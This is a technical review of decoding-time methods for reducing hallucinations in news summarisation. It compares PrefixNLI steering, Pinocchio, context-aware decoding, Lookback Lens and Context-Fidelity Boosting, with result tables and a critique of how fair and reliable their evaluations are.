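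### Why a higher threshold can make summaries less faithful

The cut-off of 0.5 is an adjustable threshold, τ, and the rule adjusts a token's logit only if p is below it. Harary and colleagues tested ten values of τ on 500 development articles from each collection. The next table shows most of these values. The MiniCheck score is the average percentage of a summary's sentences that the source supports, according to MiniCheck.

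| Threshold τ | CNN/DM: MiniCheck | CNN/DM: ROUGE-L | XSum: MiniCheck | XSum: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.2 | 17.0 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| 0.3 | 79.4 | 16.9 | 74.6 | 13.6 |
| 0.5 | 80.7 | 16.9 | 76.3 | 13.6 |
| 0.6 | 77.1 | 16.8 | 74.5 | 13.7 |
| 0.7 | 69.9 | 15.8 | 60.2 | 13.0 |
| 0.8 | 64.5 | 15.5 | 58.0 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 55.3 | 12.1 |
| 1.0 | 87.9 | 16.0 | 79.4 | 12.1 |

Raising the threshold as far as 0.5 makes the summaries slightly more faithful with almost no drop in ROUGE-L. Above 0.5, faithfulness drops sharply, then jumps to its highest value at 1.0, where ROUGE-L is about one point lower on CNN/DM and 1.5 points lower on XSum. Harary and colleagues chose 0.5 because it gave the best MiniCheck scores among the thresholds that kept ROUGE-L stable.

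Harary and colleagues describe the threshold as setting the strength of the intervention. That doesn't explain why faithfulness falls and then recovers, but the formula might. The logarithm of p / (1 − p) is positive when p is above 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.9, tokens with p between 0.5 and 0.9 receive a bonus, while better-supported tokens, with p of 0.9 or more, receive nothing.

Suppose the generator gives token A a probability of 0.60 and token B 0.10, and the verifier gives A 0.95 and B 0.70. The table shows each token's probability after the adjustment, before any rescaling.

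| Threshold τ | A (p = 0.95) | B (p = 0.70) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 6.9 | B |
| 1.0 | 1.5 million | 6.9 | A |

At 0.9, B ranks above A, although both models score A higher. At 1.0, every token with p above 0.5 gets a bonus, and the best-supported token gets the largest, so the tokens are ranked correctly again. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and Harary and colleagues did not test it, but it fits both the fall and the recovery.

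It may also explain the lower ROUGE-L at 1.0. With λ = 5 and no cut-off, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies a token's relative probability by about 160,000. Small differences in p between two well-supported tokens then outweigh almost any difference in the generator's probabilities, including those that favor relevant content.

If this is right, the results between 0.5 and 1.0 don't show how a stricter verifier would perform. A stricter rule would subtract the log-odds at the threshold, so that the adjustment was zero at τ and negative everywhere below it:

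λ × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(τ / (1 − τ))]

At τ = 0.5 the second logarithm is zero, and the formula is the same as the original one.

### Rejecting tokens outright

A penalty leaves every candidate some chance of winning. The alternative is to remove unsupported tokens altogether. Pinocchio, the decoding method by King and colleagues, does this with a set of hand-written checks and no entailment model. The checks use the generator's own signals, especially its attention to the source. There are eight checks, of three kinds:

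- Two concern confidence. For instance, a token passes if it is one of the generator's top two choices and the probability is concentrated on few tokens.
- Four concern the source. A token passes if the passages with the most attention contain it, or contain a word with a similar meaning.
- Two concern common words. A token passes if it is a very frequent word such as "the", or if a separate language model also predicts it at that point.

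A token needs to pass only one check. King and colleagues set the cut-offs by inspecting about twenty examples from each dataset. For XSum, they switched off the check that passes very frequent words, because these words can also be part of a hallucination.

With a beam width of B, Pinocchio applies the checks to the 2B most probable extended prefixes at each step and permanently rejects those that fail. If all of them fail, it backtracks by banning the current prefixes, removing the last token from each and searching again from the shortened prefixes. After too many backtracks, it stops and outputs no summary. It also discards a finished summary if the search needed several backtracks and the generator was often uncertain.

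In one XSum article, a teenager needed hospital treatment after taking tablets that police called "as yet unidentified". BART's summary called them "potentially lethal" ecstasy tablets and attributed the description to the police. With Pinocchio, the summary said police had described the drug as "unidentified".

The checks test whether a word has a basis in the source, not whether the statement is true to it, so a sentence that combines the source's words wrongly can pass. King and colleagues examined 20 unfaithful summaries that Pinocchio produced on another task, describing scientific concepts. About a fifth changed the meaning by paraphrasing wrongly or leaving something out, and another fifth treated two different things as the same.

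King and colleagues had annotators rate summaries of 282 XSum articles for consistency, fluency and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, where a consistency of 5 means fully supported. Pinocchio summarized 211 of the articles and declined the other 71 (25%). On the full test set of 11,333 articles, it declined 26%.

| | BART with beam search | BART with Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|
| Articles summarised | 282 | 211 |
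| Fully supported summaries | 28.7% | 42.2% |
| Average consistency | 3.91 | 4.19 |
| Average fluency | 4.79 | 4.65 |
| Average relevance | 4.89 | 4.89 |

The percentages in the second row have different denominators. In absolute numbers, BART wrote about 81 fully supported summaries and Pinocchio about 89. Much of the improvement in the rate comes from Pinocchio skipping articles on which BART's summaries scored 0.44 points below its average consistency score. On the 211 articles that both summarised, BART's average works out at about 4.06, so roughly half of the rise from 3.91 to 4.19 is due to skipping the harder articles.

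The rest is a real difference between summaries of the same articles. Pinocchio's summary was more consistent for 24% of the articles, less consistent for 13%, and equally consistent for the others. Only one annotator rated each summary. In a separate check on a small sample, pairs of annotators agreed 69% of the time on which of two XSum summaries was more consistent, or that they were equal. Pinocchio scored below ordinary beam search in Sridhar and Visser's smaller human study, so its advantage may not be reliable.

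Skipping an article can be useful, since a news site might prefer no summary to a false one. Pinocchio also chose what to skip better than random, as it tended to skip articles that BART summarised badly. But a method that skips a quarter of its inputs isn't directly comparable with one that always produces a summary.

On CNN/DM, Pinocchio declined to summarise only 47 of 10,990 articles and rarely backtracked, because most of BART's words there came from the source. Its settings may not suit other generators, since those that worked for BART did not work for PEGASUS, another summarisation model, in preliminary experiments.

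### Dead ends

A search reaches a dead end when none of the candidates it considers is supported. In principle, a perfect PrefixNLI verifier would prevent this. If a prefix passes, it has at least one faithful completion, and adding the next token of that completion gives a longer prefix that also passes. So until the summary is finished, some token in the vocabulary is always acceptable. Yang and Klein call a constraint "prefix-checkable" if a program can guarantee success by never choosing a word that immediately violates it.

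This guarantee doesn't hold in real searches because verifiers make mistakes and the search considers only a short list of tokens. Suppose the generator had given Jeremy a probability of 0.60, Roy 0.32 and Nicky only 0.05. Jeremy and Roy add up to 0.92, so under Harary and colleagues' settings the list would end before Nicky. With the same verifier scores as before, the penalty would move the choice from Jeremy to Roy, who is also wrong but would have 97% of the remaining probability.

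The other prefixes in the beam may help, but this depends on whether the program rescales the adjusted probabilities of each prefix's candidates to add up to 1. If it does, "Former goalkeeper Roy" loses almost no probability for being unsupported, since its only alternative is even worse. Without rescaling, it keeps the full penalty, and a prefix that began differently can outrank it.

Blocking a token can also lead the generator to express the same error in another way. In *LettucePrevent*, Beccard (2026) tested a rule that penalises any number in digits that does not occur in the source. With Mistral 7B as the generator, unsupported numbers in digits fell by 86%, from 157 to 22. When Beccard also counted numbers written as words, the reduction was only 65%. The rule also blocks correct figures that the source doesn't state, such as a percentage change calculated from two of its numbers.

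The rule should have prevented the 22 remaining cases. Beccard thinks the most likely cause is that a suppressed candidate can return through another prefix in the beam.

One way to deal with dead ends is to consider more candidate tokens. Lango and Dušek increased the number from 5 to 15, but the results hardly changed. For their simplest critic, the NLI-based score rose from 0.855 to 0.857. Perhaps the faithful tokens were already among the first five, or were too improbable to be among the first fifteen. A supported token far down the list may also fit the sentence badly.

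Backtracking instead returns to an earlier point, where better options may still exist. Pinocchio goes back one token at a time, which doesn't help if the problem began much earlier or if every alternative leads to the same problem. With first names in XSum, for example, going back led only to another first name.

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a more targeted form of backtracking for mentions of objects. The program checks an object's name only after the generator has written the whole name. If the check fails, the program returns to the point just before the name, bans the name and its synonyms, and lets the generator continue. Banning synonyms addresses the problem that Beccard found with numbers. A stricter threshold for the check removes more hallucinations but also more correct details.

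Backtracking can also limit the damage from a verifier's mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that seemingly harmless errors in a verifier can grow during generation until standard decoding methods fail badly. For example, if the errors favour an unfaithful summary over a faithful one by 5% at every token, they favour it by a factor of almost 19 after 60 tokens.

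Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, treats the possible texts as a tree in which every prefix is a branching point. At each step it moves at random, either forward to a longer prefix or back to a shorter one, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the verifier. They prove that this makes it more robust to verifier errors. Reasoning tasks motivated their work, and the proof doesn't establish how much VGB would improve summaries.

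Harary and colleagues' penalty rule has no backtracking step, so once all three prefixes in the beam contain an error, the search can only continue from them.

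## How much more faithful do the summaries become?

Harary and colleagues' penalty rule made summaries more faithful with all five generators they tested on XSum and CNN/DM. It usually removed about a quarter of the unsupported sentences. It also did better than lookahead and context-aware decoding (which needs no verifier), but they compared the methods only on a one-billion-parameter generator. Neither they nor the developers of the rival methods below tested the strongest models of 2026.

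### The PrefixNLI experiment

The experiment used 2,500 test articles from each collection. Three of the five generators were Llama 3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B). They had no extra training on either collection, only a prompt asking for an accurate and concise summary. The other two were OLMo models, which split text into tokens differently from the Llama-based verifier.

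The MiniCheck score is again the average percentage of supported sentences, here according to a version with seven billion parameters. GPT-4.1 rated the summaries of 1,000 articles per collection from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article. MAUVE, used here to measure fluency, compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones. Each cell gives the score without steering, then with it.

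| Collection and generator | MiniCheck | GPT-4.1 | ROUGE-L | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Llama 1B | 66.7 → 74.8 | 2.53 → 3.13 | 14.4 → 13.6 | 91.4 → 89.6 |
| XSum, Llama 3B | 76.2 → 82.4 | 3.34 → 3.59 | 14.3 → 14.1 | 91.6 → 91.2 |
| XSum, Llama 8B | 81.5 → 87.0 | 3.63 → 3.84 | 14.9 → 14.5 | 91.3 → 91.3 |
| XSum, OLMo 1B | 68.3 → 76.1 | 2.92 → 3.22 | 13.1 → 12.9 | 92.3 → 91.8 |
| XSum, OLMo 7B | 85.2 → 87.5 | 3.60 → 3.77 | 11.4 → 11.3 | 90.2 → 89.8 |
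| CNN/DM, Llama 1B | 71.7 → 79.2 | 3.23 → 3.41 | 18.9 → 19.8 | 79.6 → 79.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama 3B | 80.1 → 85.8 | 3.68 → 3.73 | 18.9 → 19.0 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama 8B | 87.9 → 90.8 | 3.87 → 3.90 | 19.0 → 18.9 | 79.4 → 79.1 |
| CNN/DM, OLMo 1B | 72.2 → 78.7 | 3.38 → 3.55 | 17.2 → 17.3 | 79.4 → 79.4 |
| CNN/DM, OLMo 7B | 87.9 → 90.3 | 3.95 → 4.02 | 16.3 → 16.5 | 79.5 → 79.4 |

Every MiniCheck gain is too large to be chance, since the standard errors are 0.6 points or less. The GPT-4.1 ratings also rise in every row, but for the 3B and 8B Llama models on CNN/DM they rise by only 0.05 and 0.03, about as much as chance alone could produce.

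Fluency hardly changed, except for a drop of 1.8 points for the smallest Llama model on XSum. ROUGE-L fell slightly for all five generators on XSum, which Harary and colleagues attribute to the reference summaries. For example, one article reports an attack on two men on the Linn Road. The reference adds that it happened in Larne and that the gang had baseball bats and a hatchet. The steered summary leaves out these details because they aren't in the article, so it shares fewer words with the reference.

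Harary and colleagues also show two summaries that steering corrected. One is about a rowing race in which Romania won and the British boat held off the Netherlands. Steering replaced the false claim that Britain was "second behind the Netherlands" with the correct one that the British crew held off the Dutch challenge.

The other example is less convincing. A footballer named Pidgeley had been playing for Leatherhead and could soon make his debut for Forest Green Rovers. The unsteered summary says that he "currently plays for Forest Green", which Harary and colleagues count as a hallucination, although a reader could reasonably infer that he had joined the club. The steered summary drops this claim but contains several small errors, which steering either added or failed to remove. It calls him a "Leatherhead player" and gives him "over 260 league appearances", where the article says 260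 appearances and doesn't limit them to league matches.

### Does a steered 3B model match an 8B model?

According to the abstract of *PrefixNLI*, the steered 3B Llama model matches the 8B model's faithfulness. The version Harary and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 repeats the claim.

On XSum, the steered 3B model was about as faithful as the unsteered 8B model. It scored 82.4 on MiniCheck, compared with 81.5 for the 8B model, and GPT-4.1 rated them 3.59 and 3.63. Both differences could be due to chance. On CNN/DM, the steered 3B model was behind on both measures, with 85.8 against 87.9 on MiniCheck and 3.73 against 3.87 from GPT-4.1. Steering closed almost three quarters of the original gap between the two models there as measured by MiniCheck, but about a quarter as measured by GPT-4.1.

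The comparison also uses the verifier with only one of the two models. With the verifier, the 8B model scored 87.0 on XSum and 90.8 on CNN/DM, so steering does not replace a better generator when using both is practical.

### What training on prefixes adds

Harary and colleagues ran the penalty rule with both MiniTruePrefixes and MiniTrue, their verifier before it was trained on prefixes, to measure what that training contributes. They also ran Wan and colleagues' lookahead with the 1B generator, but scored the completed summaries with MiniTrue instead of the similarity measure BS-Fact. The table shows the results on XSum.

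| Generator and metric | Unsteered | Lookahead with MiniTrue | Prefix scoring with MiniTrue | Prefix scoring with MiniTruePrefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B: MiniCheck | 66.7 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| 1B: GPT-4.1 | 2.53 | 3.03 | 3.09 | 3.13 |
| 3B: MiniCheck | 76.2 | not run | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| 3B: GPT-4.1 | 3.34 | not run | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 8B: MiniCheck | 81.5 | not run | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| 8B: GPT-4.1 | 3.63 | not run | 3.75 | 3.84 |

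Lookahead with an entailment model raised the MiniCheck score by 4.2 points on both XSum and CNN/DM, reaching 75.9 on CNN/DM, up from 71.7. By contrast, steering by entailment lowered every automatic metric in Sridhar and Visser's results on CNN/DM.

Prefix scoring with MiniTruePrefixes beat lookahead by 3.9 points on XSum and 3.3 on CNN/DM. On XSum, scoring the prefix instead of a completion added 1.5 points with MiniTrue as the verifier in both cases, and using a verifier trained on prefixes added another 2.4. The 1.5-point gain could be due to chance, though the GPT-4.1 ratings also favored scoring the prefix, and ROUGE-L was clearly higher without lookahead (13.5 against 12.8).

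With the 8B generator, MiniTrue lowered the MiniCheck score on XSum from 81.5 to 79.7. Harary and colleagues take this as evidence that prefix scoring needs a specially trained verifier. False alarms are a likely reason for the drop. On RAGTruthPrefixes, the F1 scores imply that MiniTrue wrongly rejects about 12% of faithful prefixes, twice as many as MiniTruePrefixes. A strong generator's first choice is usually right, so false alarms do more harm.

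GPT-4.1's rating of the same generator rose from 3.63 to 3.75 with MiniTrue instead of dropping. By GPT-4.1's ratings, an ordinary verifier provides most of the benefit at all three sizes on XSum, and prefix training adds only 0.04 to 0.09 points. How much prefix training matters therefore depends heavily on which judge is right.

### Why the gains shrink as generators improve

Steering raised the 1B Llama model's MiniCheck score on CNN/DM by 7.5 points but the 8B model's by only 2.9. The larger model's gain is smaller mostly because a better generator makes fewer errors to remove. The next table converts the MiniCheck scores into unsupported sentences.

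| Generator | XSum: unsupported | Share removed | CNN/DM: unsupported | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 33.3% → 25.2% | 24% | 28.3% → 20.8% | 27% |
| Llama 3B | 23.8% → 17.6% | 26% | 19.9% → 14.2% | 29% |
| Llama 8B | 18.5% → 13.0% | 30% | 12.1% → 9.2% | 24% |
| OLMo 1B | 31.7% → 23.9% | 25% | 27.8% → 21.3% | 23% |
| OLMo 7B | 14.8% → 12.5% | 16% | 12.1% → 9.7% | 20% |

For the Llama models, steering reduced the number of unsupported sentences by 24% to 30%, and the reduction did not shrink steadily as the models grew. The larger OLMo model benefited less in relative terms too. The search considered at most seven candidate tokens per prefix for this model, compared with 20 for the Llama models, so it may have missed supported alternatives more often.

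The verifier's mistakes probably also limit the improvement. On RAGTruthPrefixes, where about 8% of the prefixes are unfaithful, 43% of MiniTruePrefixes' rejections are justified. If a better generator produced only 20 unfaithful prefixes per 1,000, the same verifier would correctly reject 11 of them and wrongly reject 59 faithful ones, so the share of justified rejections would fall to 15%.

Many false alarms do no harm, because the next-best token is often faithful too. Other false alarms do damage, and steering has less benefit to offset it as the generator's errors become rarer. The remaining errors may also be subtler than those the verifier learned to detect. The verifier would then need to improve along with the generator, but Harary and colleagues used the same 1B verifier throughout.

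### Comparing predictions with and without the document

Several methods try to make summaries more faithful without an entailment model. The best known is context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced. At each step, the generator predicts the next token twice, once with the document and once without it. CAD favours tokens that the document has made more probable:

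score = (1 + α) × log P(token | document, prefix) − α × log P(token | prefix)

With α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. Harary and colleagues used α = 0.5, the value Shi and colleagues recommend for summarisation. The table below uses invented generator probabilities for the example of the goalkeeper's first name. Its last column shows the score converted back from logarithms.

| Next token | With the article | Without the article | CAD score at α = 0.5 |
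|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Roy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nicky | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

The article raises the probability of "Nicky" fifteenfold but doesn't raise the probabilities of the other names, so the correct name scores highest. If "Nicky" had a probability of 0.05 without the article, its score would be 0.26, and another name would score higher.

CAD measures how much the document influences a word, not whether the document supports it. The article about Venus Williams's car crash reported a death, so it probably made "died" much more likely after her name. CAD would then have boosted "died", the word that made BART's summaries false.

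In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi and colleagues tested CAD on the OPT, GPT, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families. It improved factuality metrics for LLaMA by 14.3%, for example, and on CNN/DM it raised ROUGE-L for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA by 21%. They found the method especially useful when the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

In Harary and colleagues' experiment with the 1B Llama model, CAD raised the MiniCheck score from 66.7 to 70.1 on XSum and from 71.7 to 75.5 on CNN/DM. These gains were about the same as lookahead's and roughly half those from prefix scoring. CAD had the highest ROUGE-L of any method on CNN/DM (20.4) and the lowest on XSum (12.4).

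A year before CAD, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, had used a similar contrast, but only where the generator was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Above a threshold τ, the token's score becomes

log P(token | document, prefix) − λ × log P(token | prefix)

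where a separate language model supplies the second probability. Below the threshold, the search uses the generator's log-probability as usual. At λ = 1 the formula is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the document, which measures how much more likely the document makes the token.

The idea is based on measurements from human-written XSum summaries in which hallucinations had been labeled. The generator's entropy was higher at the first token of a hallucination than at faithful tokens, averaging 3.1 against 2.4 for one of the two generators tested. This fits King and colleagues' account, in which a model falls back on common phrases when it's unclear from the article what to write.

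The effect on the finished summaries was small and inconsistent. For BART with a beam width of 5, FACTScore, a classifier trained for XSum, rose from 0.126 to 0.128, while FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227. For a weaker summariser, FACTScore rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and FactCC fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because FactCC was trained on CNN/DM, but they had no human ratings to test which metric was more accurate.

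In one of their examples, the contrast introduced an error. A drunk driver had hit and killed a man on a motorbike. Without the contrast, the weaker summariser wrote that a driver had been jailed for causing "the death of a man". With it, the summariser wrote that the crash had "killed a couple". The word "couple" does appear in the article, where the driver admits he had drunk "a couple of pints". If that is where the word came from, the method rewarded it for its link to the article even though the summary used it with a different meaning.

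### Choosing among short chunks

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, looked for signs of hallucination in the generator's attention. A language model has many attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens in its own way. For every head, they calculated the lookback ratio

A(document) / [A(document) + A(summary)]

where A(document) is the head's average attention to a token of the document, and A(summary) is its average attention to a token of the summary so far. A ratio near 1 means that the head is looking mostly at the document. A simple linear classifier then predicts from all the ratios together whether a passage is faithful. Its training data were about 1,000 CNN/DM summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat, in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinations.

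The classifier chooses among continuations of eight tokens rather than individual tokens, because the generator calculates its attention before the next token is known, so all the candidates for that token share the same ratios. The generator draws eight continuations at random, the classifier picks the best one, and the program adds it to the summary and repeats the process. If all eight contain an error, the classifier can't avoid one.

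GPT-4o judged the summaries of 1,000 XSum articles. With greedy decoding, 49.0% were free of hallucinations. The next table shows the results when the attention classifier picked the chunks and when a large entailment model from Vectara picked them.

| Chunks chosen by | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 53.2% | 58.6% | 57.7% |
| Vectara's entailment model | 57.3% | 59.0% | 62.1% |

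The method in the second row also steers with an entailment model, at the level of chunks. It did at least as well as the attention classifier at every chunk length and best with the longest chunks, probably because they contain more text to evaluate. But its entailment model was trained on about 731,000 examples, and a poor verifier can make summaries less faithful at the chunk level too. When Chuang and colleagues used a smaller entailment model trained on the same limited data as their own classifier, only 44.1% of summaries were faithful, fewer than with greedy decoding.

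Drawing chunks at random doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Classifiers based on the generator's internal representations chose among chunks in the same way but reached only 47.5% to 48.9% with eight-token chunks. The attention classifier also worked on Llama-2-13B-Chat without retraining, after a regression matched up the two models' attention heads. The improvement over greedy decoding was smaller on that model, at 3.2 percentage points.

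### Boosting words from the source

Context-Fidelity Boosting (CFB) adds a bonus to the logit of every token that occurs in the source. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, took the idea from watermarking, which marks machine-written text by slightly favouring a chosen set of tokens. They tested three versions:

- The static version gives every source token the same bonus, δ.
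- The context-aware version makes the bonus larger if the source strongly changes the generator's predictions. It measures the change by a divergence D between 0 and 1 and sets the bonus to δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D.
- The token-aware version redistributes this bonus, giving more to tokens that receive much attention or resemble the rest of the source in meaning.

A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's probability relative to tokens outside the source by e², or about 7.4. In the goalkeeper example, if the article contains "Nicky" but not the other two names, the scores become 1.11 for Nicky, 0.50 for Jeremy and 0.30 for Roy. But if the article also mentions a teammate called Roy, his name gets the same bonus and has the highest score, 2.22. An entailment model can reject "Former goalkeeper Roy" if Roy was a defender, but a static bonus for source words can't.

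The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. AdaCAD and COIECD are variants of CAD that adjust the contrast to the situation.

| Method | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 45.8 | 94.6 |
| AdaCAD | 42.8 | 87.7 |
| COIECD | 51.9 | 83.5 |
| CFB, static | 66.3 | 95.2 |
| CFB, context-aware | 66.9 | 97.2 |
| CFB, token-aware | 55.3 | 94.3 |

CFB has a large lead on XSum. However, Zhang and colleagues give no summarisation scores for the generator without intervention, so the table doesn't show how much, if at all, CFB improves on ordinary decoding. The most elaborate of the three versions was the least faithful for this generator on both datasets.

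Three annotators rated token-aware CFB 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 for CAD and 4.03 for AdaCAD. Half of the 200 examples were CNN/DM summaries, and the other half were answers to questions from NQ-Swap, a test in which the given passage contradicts common knowledge. In the automatic evaluation, AdaCAD answered at least twice as many NQ-Swap questions correctly as token-aware CFB with every generator. The human ratings are averaged over both tasks, so they don't show how much of CFB's higher rating came from the summaries.

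### How even the comparisons are

The experiments differ in almost everything that affects faithfulness, so their gains can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | How it chooses tokens | Compared with | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixNLI penalty | beam search, width 3 | standard generation, lookahead, CAD | MiniCheck, GPT-4.1 |
| Mutual information | beam search, width 5 | beam search, width 5 | FACTScore, FactCC |
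| Lookback Lens | best of eight random chunks | greedy decoding, other classifiers | GPT-4o |
| CFB | random sampling | CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD | FactKB, human ratings |

The choice between sampling and beam search can affect faithfulness more than steering does. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used AlignScore, an entailment-based metric, to score the same generators under different decoding methods. On XSum, the 3B Llama model scored 86.1 with beam search, 83.6 with greedy decoding and 67.3 with random sampling. The gap was smaller on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, where it scored 91.4 with beam search and 83.7 with sampling.

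This affects the comparison between CAD and prefix scoring, because Harary and colleagues ran CAD with random sampling, as its developers recommend, and prefix scoring, their own method, with beam search. Their version of CAD sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so its disadvantage was probably smaller than the gap Ye and colleagues measured for random sampling. Even so, some of prefix scoring's 4.7-point lead over CAD on XSum may come from beam search.

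The same question arises for the unsteered baseline, which Harary and colleagues describe only as standard generation. The gains are due to the penalty if the baseline used the same beam of three, but beam search contributed to them if the baseline sampled. The comparison between MiniTrue and MiniTruePrefixes avoids this problem because only the verifier changes.

The methods were also tuned unequally. Harary and colleagues chose the threshold for their penalty using MiniCheck scores on development articles, then used MiniCheck as their main measure of success. They ran CAD with its recommended settings, which its developers had chosen for other models.

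*Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison for question answering. It tested its method against CAD and several of CAD's variants using the same passages, prompts, sampling temperature and length limits, and gave every method an equal tuning budget. Summarisation needs a similar test that includes prefix scoring, lookahead and plain beam search, all using the same generator.

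### Stronger generators

The steady reduction of about a quarter for the Llama models may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. The largest generator that Harary and colleagues steered has eight billion parameters, and Chuang's and Zhang's groups tested none larger than 13 billion. The strongest models could still improve, since several leading models had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's harder leaderboard.

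One reason is the length of the documents. Harary and colleagues trained their verifier on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, while some of Vectara's articles have 32,000. They also trained and tested it only on English, and their summarisation tests used only news, whereas the leaderboard includes law, medicine and finance. A verifier for these documents would have to find the relevant passage in a long text and judge technical claims. It would also have to raise few false alarms, because most of a strong generator's sentences are already faithful. A larger entailment model trained on long documents might manage this, but Harary and colleagues tested no verifier larger than 1 billion parameters in the search.

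## Do the measured gains reflect real faithfulness?

Harary and colleagues measured faithfulness with two automatic judges, MiniCheck and GPT-4.1, and both gave steered summaries higher average scores. For small generators the improvement is probably at least partly real, because the two judges agree despite having different weaknesses. The evidence is much weaker for the 8B Llama model on CNN/DM, where GPT-4.1's average rating rose by only 0.03 on a five-point scale.

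Human ratings of the summaries would help settle the matter, but Harary and colleagues included none in their 2025 paper, and their abstract for the ACL version of July 2026 mentions none. They rely on earlier work showing that both judges' scores correlate with human judgements.

### When the judge resembles the verifier

MiniTruePrefixes, which steers the search, and MiniCheck, which evaluates the results, are both trained to predict whether a source supports a text. Both were trained partly on artificial errors. GPT-4 inserted some into MiniTruePrefixes' training data, and *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes the small version of MiniCheck as trained on synthetic errors. If the two models miss the same kinds of error, steering could replace errors that MiniCheck detects with ones it misses.

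A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let s be the true share of supported sentences, a the share of supported sentences that the judge accepts, and b the share of unsupported sentences that it wrongly accepts. Then

score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose the source supports 85% of the summary sentences, and the judge accepts 98% of the supported sentences and 30% of the unsupported ones. The score is 87.8. If steering leaves just as many unsupported sentences but makes their errors harder to notice, so that the judge accepts half of them, the score rises to 90.8 although the summaries are no more faithful. The 8B model's actual MiniCheck scores on CNN/DM were close to these, at 87.9 without steering and 90.8 with it.

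These values of s, a and b are invented, and the same formula also supports a counterargument. If steering doesn't change a or b, the difference in scores is the true difference multiplied by (a − b), here 0.68. The judge's errors then make the improvement look smaller, so a measured gain of 2.9 points would mean a true gain of 4.3. The errors exaggerate the gain only if steering changes which sentences the judge gets wrong.

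Harary and colleagues also chose their penalty threshold by MiniCheck score. This choice can explain only a few points of the gains, since thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 all scored within about 2.5 points of each other on CNN/DM and 3.5 on XSum. That range is small compared with the 1B Llama model's gains of about 8 points, but not compared with the 8B model's gain of 2.9.

The average GPT-4.1 rating rose for every generator on both collections, even though GPT-4.1 was not used to choose the threshold. GPT-4.1 was prompted to list errors, such as outside information or opinions presented as facts, and then rate the summary. A 4 means slight inconsistencies that don't affect the main points, and a 2 means that nearly half the summary is inconsistent.

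GPT-4.1 is not fully independent of the verifier either, because its predecessor GPT-4 marked or planted the errors in the prefix training data. But steering with MiniTrue, the verifier before that training, also raised GPT-4.1's ratings of all three Llama models on XSum. So the verifier's training on GPT-4's criteria for errors can't fully explain the higher ratings.

### Copying the source

A program that outputs the first sentence of every article would be almost perfectly faithful without understanding the text. A summariser can likewise become more faithful by rephrasing less, so a gain in faithfulness means more if the summaries stay as abstractive as before.

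Wan and colleagues point out that lookahead's 29.9% relative gain in fully factual XSum summaries was four times the 7.3% fall in MINT, which measures rephrasing. But the two percentages are on different scales, so their ratio doesn't show how much of the improvement came from copying. A little more copying might lower MINT only slightly and still prevent many errors.

The experiment with a search that also rewarded rephrasing is more informative, because the summaries became only slightly less faithful. If copying had produced the whole improvement, rewarding rephrasing should have reduced faithfulness much more.

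Harary and colleagues don't report how much their summaries copy from the source. Their verifier could favor some copying, since it often rejects statements that the source only implies. In their rowing example, the article says Romania and New Zealand "proved too strong", and the steered summary says they "proved too powerful". The unsteered summary rephrases more freely and makes more mistakes. It adds the Netherlands to the crews that beat Britain and says the next championships are in 2024, a year the article doesn't mention.

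### Leaving things out

The MiniCheck score is the percentage of a summary's sentences that are supported, so it doesn't penalise omissions. A summary with three supported sentences and one unsupported one scores 75. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 100, and it stays at 100 if two of the supported sentences are deleted too. Adding four trivial but supported sentences to the original summary would raise its score to 87.5 without removing the error.

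The score also depends on how a summary divides its claims into sentences. The unsteered summary of the article about the footballer Pidgeley puts everything in one sentence, so a single error reduces its score to 0. The steered summary has three sentences, so it would score 67 if a judge rejected only the one about "over 260 league appearances".

Steering introduced only one of that sentence's two errors, the word "over". The unsteered summary already limited the number to league games. A prefix verifier should accept "He has made over", since "over 250 appearances" would be faithful, but it should reject the prefix once "260" is added.

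Two of the three steered summaries that Harary and colleagues print are clipped like headlines. One reads, "Men attacked on Linn road, taken to hospitals for treatment. Police appeal for information". A clipped sentence makes fewer claims that could be wrong, but it can be harder to read. Still, the examples don't show that steering shortens summaries. The rowing summary has 41 words without steering and 39 with it, while the Pidgeley summary grows from 15 words to 27. Harary and colleagues don't report average lengths.

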